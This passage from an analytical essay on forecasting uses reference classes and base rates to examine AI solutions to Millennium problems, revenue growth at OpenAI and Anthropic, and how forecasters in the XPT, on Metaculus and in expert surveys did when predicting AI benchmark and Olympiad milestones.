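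But nobody wrote down the wider list in advance, and these two problems come to mind because AI has just settled them. If the class contains only them and the six Millennium problems that were open at the start of 2026, AI solved four of the eight within the year. Giving each of the four remaining Millennium problems the same 50% chance would make at least one solution 94% likely. If the class should have included 30 problems of similar fame, the same four successes would be out of 30, and the chance of at least one solution would fall to 44%.

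A fairer test would use a list compiled for another purpose, such as the 84 conjectures that Hisano and Sornette counted as open in 2012. A researcher could check how many were still open at the start of 2026 and how many of those AI solved during the year. This sample would include the problems AI failed to solve, and it would be larger than the Millennium list.

The wider class still shows that the Millennium results were not isolated. Anthropic also posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so two companies reached both computer science results at about the same time. When a new generation of models makes a problem solvable, more than one company may solve it within weeks. A forecaster should count such a problem once, even if it has two proofs.

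### Proved, published and awarded

The 50% estimate is for a complete, computer-checked proof. It would be far too high for a prize, which can come no sooner than two years after publication. In its December 2026 statement, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified", but defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluation.

Perelman's prize came in 2010, more than seven years after he put his first paper online, as Naru News notes. The delay could be longer for a proof that nobody yet understands. For Navier–Stokes, the Clay institute will also look especially closely at whether the solution depends crucially on earlier work, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). Such dependence could affect who gets the credit.

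A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people must decide whether it proves the theorem that the company announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), by the committee of physicists who examined the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, describes an example. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A forecasting question that resolves on a company's announcement could therefore resolve too early, even when the Lean code has no errors.

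Traders have sometimes overlooked these delays. In June 2026, they put the chance of another prize before 2028 at 13% in Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* Under the two-year rule, the winning solution had to be published before 2026, and no unawarded problem had an accepted solution by then. The chance should have been close to 0% unless the institute changed its rules. A prize before 2030, which traders put at 38%, is at least possible for a proof published in 2027. But the market's rules generally exclude disproofs, so a prize for Navier–Stokes might not count.

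The Metaculus question with a median of December 2035 could also stay open for years. It requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and it is unclear whether either AI system worked independently. OpenAI's staff chose which problems to pursue and passed ideas between groups of agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof. A strict reading of the question could exclude both solutions, which would mean the median has not yet been shown to be wrong.

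## Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

Forecasting a company's revenue should be easier than forecasting a proof, because thousands of large companies have published their accounts for decades. Greg Burnham used this record in an October 2025 analysis for Epoch AI to judge whether OpenAI could grow as fast as it planned. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and had projected $100 billion for 2028, with planned growth of 2.3 times in 2026, 2 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028.

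OpenAI's recent deals with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied costs of roughly $1.3 trillion within a decade. The company presumably meant to pay part of that from its planned revenue, or by borrowing against that revenue.

### Companies that made the climb

Burnham found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose annual revenue grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Outside the United States, the only case that stood out was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

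| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |
| OpenAI's plan | 3 |

The seven US companies grew at a median rate of about 30% a year during the climb. OpenAI would have to almost double its revenue every year.

None of the seven took three years or less, so Laplace's rule gives OpenAI a 1/9 chance, or 11%. That would be far too high for an ordinary company with $10 billion in revenue, because most such companies never reach $100 billion and Burnham's class includes only those that did.

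OpenAI had grown unusually fast, though, passing $1 billion in revenue only in 2023. Burnham found four other US companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Google later reached $100 billion, but the others had yet to pass $40 billion. Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%, for this class, which is higher than 11% only because the class has fewer failures.

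He also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia did it two years in a row. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both Gilead and Cheniere then leveled off and fell.

Burnham's conclusion from the outside view was "probably not". His best counterargument was OpenAI's current growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated that revenue had grown 3.2x a year since the end of 2023. At that pace, revenue would go from $13 billion to $100 billion in 21 months, so OpenAI could slow down considerably and still succeed. Companies also seemed to be reaching $100 billion faster than they used to, since six of the seven had done so in the last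 fifteen years.

It was less clear who would pay. OpenAI expected $50 billion of its 2028 revenue to come directly from ChatGPT, equivalent to 210 million "Plus" subscriptions. In April 2025 it had 20 million paying subscribers of all kinds. Burnham thought OpenAI might also take advertising and shopping revenue from Google, Amazon and Meta. He roughly estimated that OpenAI would earn about $220 billion from business use if AI raised productivity by 10% in the fifth of the world's $110 trillion economy that people could do remotely, and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain. This suggests the market could be big enough, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI could win it in three years.

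### How the choices change the answer

How unusual OpenAI's revenue plan looks depends most on the thresholds used to measure growth. Nvidia took eight years to go from $10 billion to $100 billion, but nearly all of the growth came in two years, when its revenue more than quadrupled from about $28 billion. OpenAI planned to go from $13 billion to $30 billion in one year and then to about $96 billion in two more. Gilead had managed the first step and Nvidia the second. No company had done both in a row, but the plan looks less extraordinary as two steps than as a single climb that no company had made in under five years.

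Adjusting for inflation changes which companies count as fast starters. Google reported revenue of $6.1 billion for 2005, Uber $7.9 billion for 2017 and Cheniere $8.0 billion for 2018, each worth about $10 billion in 2024 dollars. Without the adjustment, Moderna would be the only company to have made the climb to $10 billion in three years. The adjustment hardly affects OpenAI's own target, because prices might rise 10% over three years while its revenue has to grow almost eightfold.

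Burnham suggested that share of GDP might be a better measure than dollars. Revenue of $100 billion in 2024 dollars was about 0.7% of US GDP in 1992 and about 0.3% in 2024. The threshold has therefore become easier to reach, which may explain part of the trend toward faster climbs. But the economy also grew while the seven companies were climbing, so their shares of GDP rose less than tenfold. Measured this way, a tenfold rise in three years would be even further outside the historical record.

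He limited the main class to US companies to keep differences in market access, politics and the supply of capital from confusing the comparison. This excludes ByteDance's five years, although a Chinese internet company may be a better match for OpenAI than Walmart is. He also left out companies that grew mainly through mergers. That makes sense for studying demand, but revenue gained through a merger would count in a question about reported revenue alone, so the base rate for that question should include those companies.

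Burnham had no full database of company revenues. He gathered the cases largely by asking three AI models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and checked some of the answers by hand. He asked readers to send him any examples of faster growth.

One is Enron, the energy trader, which reported revenue of $40 billion in 1999 and $101 billion in 2000. That is a bigger one-year multiple than Gilead's, from a much larger base. Before adjusting for inflation, Enron's revenue had grown from $13 billion to $101 billion in four years. The company went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and much of its revenue growth came from counting the full value of the energy it traded instead of its margin. A forecaster could reasonably exclude Enron, but should do so deliberately, because a single missing case matters a great deal when a forecast rests on a count of zero.

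### Letting a computer choose the class

In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), the economist Etienne Theising tried to replace such judgments with a statistical rule. Theising used the accounts of 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019, excluding finance and real estate.

To forecast a company's growth over the next year, the best version of the method starts with every company in every year of a 30-year window for which the following year's growth is already known. It describes each case by the company's sales, assets, profit margin, stock-market valuation and recent growth, and compresses these measures into three. It then ranks the cases on each of the three and keeps those closest to the company in question on at least one. The forecast is the distribution of the following year's growth rates among the cases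 kept.

Theising tested this on past data by checking where each company's actual growth fell within its forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth, half fall below the median, and so on. Across nine such points, the best version was off by an average of 0.05 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points using all companies in a five-year window regardless of similarity, 0.57 choosing companies by size, and 0.73 choosing them by industry.

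Surprisingly, selecting companies by size and industry did worse than not selecting at all. People usually look for these similarities, and Burnham defined his class by size. Past growth and changes in profit margin were much better guides in Theising's tests, which supports giving more weight to OpenAI's 3.2-fold growth. But most companies in the data were small, with median sales of $68 million in 1982–84 dollars, so the tests show little about companies with more than $10 billion in sales.

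The error of 0.05 points is also biased low, because Theising tried 67,420 combinations of measures and settings for each forecast period and reported the best. A class can be well calibrated without being informative. The class of all companies gives every company the same forecast, yet it was only half a point off.

For Amazon in 2018, the method picked 1,073 comparable cases from 109,792 candidates. Financial analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by 14% to 23% over the following year, which put their forecasts between the 73rd and 80th percentiles of those cases. Theising thought the analysts should reconsider forecasts this high, but Amazon's sales grew by 20% in 2019, within their range.

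The method had underestimated Amazon before. In the method's forecasts from 1995 to 2017, Amazon far outgrew its class for the first three years and then stayed between the 50th and 90th percentiles, usually near the 75th. Theising took this as confirmation that the method gives sensible results. But if the class had been right for Amazon, Amazon's growth should have been below the median in about half of those last 20 years, and it never was. Forecasts can be accurate across thousands of companies and still be too low every year for the same exceptional company.

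The same data can give very different base rates for OpenAI. Its plan required revenue to grow 97% a year for three years. About one in 40 companies in the data grew that fast, nearly all from a much smaller base, but large companies almost never do. The data include about 7,600 annual revenue figures above roughly $17 billion in 2024 dollars. Burnham's four doublings and Enron's would together make up fewer than one in 1,500 of these, though the periods don't match exactly.

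### Annual and annualized revenue

Burnham's class uses revenue for a whole year, while most news about AI companies gives *annualized revenue*, also called a run rate, which projects sales from a short period, such as a month, over a full year. The two are easy to confuse. For example, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, and the company also expected $13 billion in revenue for all of 2025.

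A fast-growing company's annualized revenue is much higher than its revenue over the last twelve months. If revenue triples every year at a steady pace, the annualized figure in December is about 1.65 times the revenue for the year, and it passes $100 billion five or six months before the twelve-month total. OpenAI's figures roughly fit this pattern. According to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, the company's chief financial officer put annualized revenue above $20 billion in 2025, which is at least 1.5 times the $13 billion in revenue expected for the year.

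There is no standard way to calculate a run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes OpenAI's run rate as income from active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune.

The companies also count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. The profit is the same either way, and Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods follow US accounting rules.

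In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. Mills later found that this figure came from an attempt to count partner sales the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted a direct comparison. By OpenAI's usual method, the figure was about $50 billion. The higher figure is 40% above the lower one, a gap equal to about three and a half months of growth at OpenAI's earlier rate. A question about reaching $100 billion needs to specify the method as well as the period.

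### Results to December 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times (2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

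| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| September 2026, annualized | about $77 billion | almost $50 billion |
| Whole of 2026, estimated | at least $50 billion | about $35 billion |

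The September figure for Anthropic assumes steady growth within the quarter. It is only about 10% above the $70 billion OpenAI would have had if partner sales were counted in full, so the gap between the two companies was smaller than the gap in their reported revenues. The full-year estimates assume that Anthropic's fourth quarter is no worse than its third and that OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion.

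Anthropic has grown faster than any company in Burnham's class. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. Together with the quarterly figures, this implies 2025 revenue of between $4 billion and $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so it was under $1 billion in 2024. Anthropic therefore went from less than $1 billion to about $50 billion in two years. Because it never had a year with revenue near $10 billion, it has no starting year for Burnham's comparison.

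To reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027, Anthropic has to average $25 billion a quarter, 47% more than in its latest quarter. Its quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 47%. If the growth rate halves every quarter, 2027 revenue will be almost exactly $100 billion. If it keeps falling by two-thirds each quarter, as it just did, the total will be about $84 billion. Anthropic seems more likely than not to reach $100 billion in 2027, and even reaching it in 2028 would be far faster growth than Tesla's or Meta's.

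Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below the company's internal target. But that target was newer and higher than the plan Burnham examined, which called for $30 billion in revenue in 2026. Revenue of $35 billion in 2026 would be about 2.7 times the $13 billion expected for 2025, a larger one-year multiple than Gilead, Nvidia, Cheniere or Enron achieved when starting from more than $10 billion.

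Burnham's "probably not" still can't be scored, because OpenAI has until the end of 2028. To bring in $100 billion that year, OpenAI has to double its annualized revenue by about the middle of 2028, which requires growth of 55% a year. That is slow by OpenAI's standards, but two months without growth are a reason for caution. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the third quarter as a rebound from an earlier period of slower growth, so this pause may not last either. The chance of reaching $100 billion now seems somewhat better than even, compared with the 11% or 17% estimated from the historical classes a year earlier.

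### After the first exception

Burnham asked about OpenAI, but Anthropic is now more likely to reach $100 billion first. The probability that at least one AI company would do it within three years was higher from the start. If three companies each had an independent 11% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 30%.

If Anthropic passes $100 billion within three years, how much this raises the estimate for the next company depends on the reference class. Adding one success to the seven US companies raises the result of Laplace's rule from 11% to 20%. Adding it to the four fast starters raises the result from 17% to 29%. A class of only AI companies with a known outcome would have one success in one case, for an estimate of 67%. In a class of all large companies, with thousands of yearly results, one more success would barely change the estimate.

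The right figure depends on which causes of Anthropic's growth the next company shares. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue is no more likely to grow tenfold in three years because Anthropic did. Another AI developer probably is, since Anthropic has shown that businesses will spend this much on AI. But that developer would also have to compete with Anthropic for customers, because money a business spends on Claude is no longer available for ChatGPT. Mathematical milestones differ in this respect, since one laboratory's proof doesn't make it harder for another to prove a different theorem. Forlini attributes part of OpenAI's stall to the poor reception of its latest model, and describes competition as especially strong for business customers, among whom Anthropic has gained ground.

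Annual base rates also lag for companies growing this fast, so Anthropic's quarterly accounts are a better starting point for forecasting its 2027 revenue than the record of annual doublings. Of the four companies that more than doubled their annual revenue from above $10 billion, counting Enron, only Nvidia doubled it again the next year. That record would give Anthropic about a one-in-four chance of going from $50 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2027. But its third-quarter revenue was already running at $68 billion a year, so much of the increase needed for 2027 has happened.

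## How forecasters did on AI milestones set in 2022

Unlike Burnham's revenue forecast, many older forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and related technologies. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar risks. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organizers gave prizes for good arguments.

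By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had given to four AI outcomes that later occurred. One was a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The others were scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

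| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are not independent evidence, because a language model that reasons better will probably do better on all four tests. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four and the experts' figures 1 in 500, so the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, if Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would be the chance of gold, and the results would favor the experts by less than 4 to 1.

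There were also few AI experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports between five and nine of them on two other XPT questions, about the arrival of very capable AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If the Olympiad question drew similar numbers, one or two experts could have changed their group's figure considerably.

### What the forecasters relied on

Judging by their written reasons, forecasters who gave low forecasts mostly doubted that past rates of progress would continue, rather than trusting those rates too much. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) summarizes the arguments about how quickly developers would reduce the computing needed to train an image classifier. Forecasters who extended the past rate gave answers above the median, while those at or below the median expected progress to slow. One team wrote,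 "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question," and found stagnation as plausible as further exponential growth.

Spending on the largest training runs shows the same pattern. Epoch AI extrapolated past spending to get growth of 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 to 2050 implied 6% to 11%, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. The long period explains part of this gap, since even 34% a year would multiply spending about 2,000 times by 2050. But the superforecasters' short-range forecast was also low. Their median for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022. Teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that big companies were cutting costs and that the growth could not last.

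Some participants used historical base rates to justify low forecasts, but not rates of AI progress. They argued that very high growth rates tend to fall back toward the average, or that people had made overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. One team said its main disagreement was between forecasters who extended the trend of the past year or two and those who took this "long view". Several teams mentioned failed predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Failed predictions are also a biased sample, because bold predictions that fail are easier to remember than cautious ones that turn out too slow. Another team cited AI researchers' record of reaching milestones sooner than expected.

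In these discussions, people used the past rate of AI progress to argue for higher forecasts and the record of past AI predictions to argue for lower ones, so it would be wrong to say that base rates in general caused the misses. The arguments come from questions about efficiency, spending and general AI, so they are only indirect evidence about the Olympiad and the benchmarks. On MATH itself, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) quotes a participant who took Steinhardt's own contest, where everyone had greatly underestimated progress, "as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

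### An earlier contest on the same benchmarks

Steinhardt began that contest in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH, MMLU, an image benchmark and a video benchmark at the end of June in each of the next four years. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%.

This was a reasonable forecast of ordinary progress. Five improvements of the typical size in Erdil and Sevilla's data on benchmark records would have raised the record from 6.9% to 12.5%, almost exactly what the forecasters predicted. Instead, Google's Minerva model improved the record by 2.6 log-odds units in one step, nearly as much as o3 later did on FrontierMath. The forecasters gave too little probability to such a jump. A forecast based on Erdil and Sevilla's data would also have put its probability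 at only about 1% for a first improvement.

Google published the result on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single scored forecast, although MMLU also rose faster than expected, to 67.5% instead of 57.1%. Progress was slower than expected on one of the image benchmarks, which tests whether models can recognize pictures altered to fool them.

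Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, combining the overall trend with a list of ways models might improve. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. For MATH, he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed happened.

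He ranked the Metaculus community slightly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. His ranking of the XPT groups was provisional because the tournament's questions were about 2024, not 2023. He compared their forecasts with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 that were made a year later. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. A result should exceed the 95th percentile of a well-calibrated forecast only 5% of the time.

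Some of the forecasters may have missed recent news. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva scored in mid-2022. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and says they may also have run out of time. After the tournament, when the teams had shared information, their forecasts were much higher.

Other information was secret. A participant in both contests said they skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. GPT-4 set the 86.4% record in March 2023, but OpenAI had probably trained it before the XPT closed. Forecasters on this question were partly guessing what a company had already built, which even a complete record of published results would not have shown.

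Forecasts made close to the deadline can look impressive because little is left to predict. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by 2025. Their final forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but they could update their answers until the question closed on January 1, 2025, when most of the scores were already known. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters had expected about 52% by June 2025.

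Even a benchmark score can be disputed. Soon after Steinhardt published his 2023 review, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH by running code. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores, objected that the benchmark was meant to exclude calculators. A forecast of about 80% for 2024 could therefore already have looked too low or still been open, depending on whether the resolution criterion allowed running code.

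### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Participants in the XPT overestimated progress on two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

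The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The AI results may show little about who forecasts better in general, because people who expect rapid change will do well in whichever fields change rapidly.

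Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. As Sempere warned, predicting no change does well on such questions until something changes. The results still count against the idea that forecasters would have done better by ignoring the past.

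Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of AI researchers with what happened later. In 2016, Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good high-school history essay. By 2023, their median dates had been too late for six milestones and too early for another six. Grace repeated the survey with mostly different researchers in the summer of 2022. This time, nine milestones had come sooner than the median date and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals.

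The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is limited evidence of pessimism, because no milestone could have counted as late. Alexander was writing in 2023, and every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later. Five of the nine also came from one system, ChatGPT. The misses outside the 90% intervals are stronger evidence, since a quarter of the milestones had arrived by dates that the researchers considered very unlikely. At least three had happened before the survey began, including AI beating top poker players in 2019, so some of the researchers were probably unaware of results in their own field.

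The Olympiad question in the XPT has a similar bias. It asked when AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won by then. If AI had failed, the question would presumably still be open, and a forecaster who had expected gold in 2030 would not yet have gotten credit. Forecasts that were too slow are therefore overrepresented in early reviews of "when" questions. The benchmark questions had a fixed date, so they don't have this problem.

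Alexander also suspects that people often choose a date that sounds a reasonable distance away. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their earlier dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always named the same distance. This habit did little harm in 2016, when "about six years away" happened to be right for several milestones.

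One of Alexander's comparisons tests Metaculus forecasters against Laplace's rule, which makes predictions mechanically from a count of past events. Across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, the forecasters beat the rule by 1.25 points on a standard score. On the 56 questions about AI, they beat it by 0.88 points, about 70% as much. (Alexander says "about half", which doesn't match these figures.) AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it.

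### The Olympiad a year later

In 2024, a Google system solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for silver, but took two to three days. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, according to Dawn (2025). Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's result was an official gold-medal performance. About 8% of human contestants win gold. Five contestants beat both AI systems that year with perfect scores, and publicly available models still did worse than human medalists.

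The next contest took place in Shanghai in July 2026. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, each announced a perfect score. The companies had a limited time to submit answers, and received the problems after the human contestants had finished. Only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points.

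At least seven developers, including Google DeepMind with its 2025 result, reached gold level within a year of the first gold. Six of them had full marks, although four of those scores came from Das's own test. The contest takes place once a year, so a repeat at a new Olympiad would take at least a year. If a gold by a second developer counts as a repeat, the wait was only days.

The Olympiad result clearly shows how an absolute milestone can become ordinary. A forecaster in August 2025 would have learned very little from AI having won gold at only one of the 66 Olympiads since 1959. Laplace's rule gives a 2/68, or 3%, chance of a repeat in 2026, which is roughly the chance the superforecasters had given for gold by 2025. The rule would have been a bad way to forecast an ability that two companies already had and several others were trying to match.

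In 2025, forecasters could still ask whether AI would beat the best human contestants. Now that several systems have scored 42, the best possible result is a tie.

### Forecasts scored since 2025

More recent forecasts have corrected only some of the error. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which 413 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

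Some forecasters now overestimate AI progress. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, because he expected faster progress. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also placed well, made the same mistake on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Half the participants expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030, so they were not a typical group. But participants with later dates predicted 2025 about as accurately as those with earlier dates, so a good score for one year is weak evidence of whose long-range forecast is right.

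The institute behind the XPT now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AI did so within a year. This suggests that the experts placed too little of that probability in the first few years, though it doesn't show that 60% was wrong.

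In a more precise test in the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete in 80% of attempts by the end of the year, a stricter version of METR's usual time horizon. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

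After 18 days, the public's forecast for December was already too low. Only about another 10% to 13% of progress would exceed the other two forecasts, and almost eight months remained, so they were almost certainly too low as well. As with GPT-4 in 2022, the model that upset the forecasts already existed when many people were making them. Forecasters who start from the latest published result may need to consider which models companies have finished but not yet had tested.

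Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panel members who answered both surveys raised their forecasts of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did, and they now expect faster progress than the experts on the time-horizon questions, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT. Even people who already expected very fast progress have sometimes underestimated it, as the AI Futures Project's large revision in November 2026 shows.

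The panel's longer forecasts still imply that progress will slow sharply. The median expert predicted that the time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which requires it to double about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in September 2027, or in early 2027 if counted from METR's May result. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. A slowdown is possible, especially if longer tasks require abilities that current training doesn't improve much. But many of the XPT's forecasters also expected a slowdown in 2022, so predicting one now requires a specific reason to think it will come this time.
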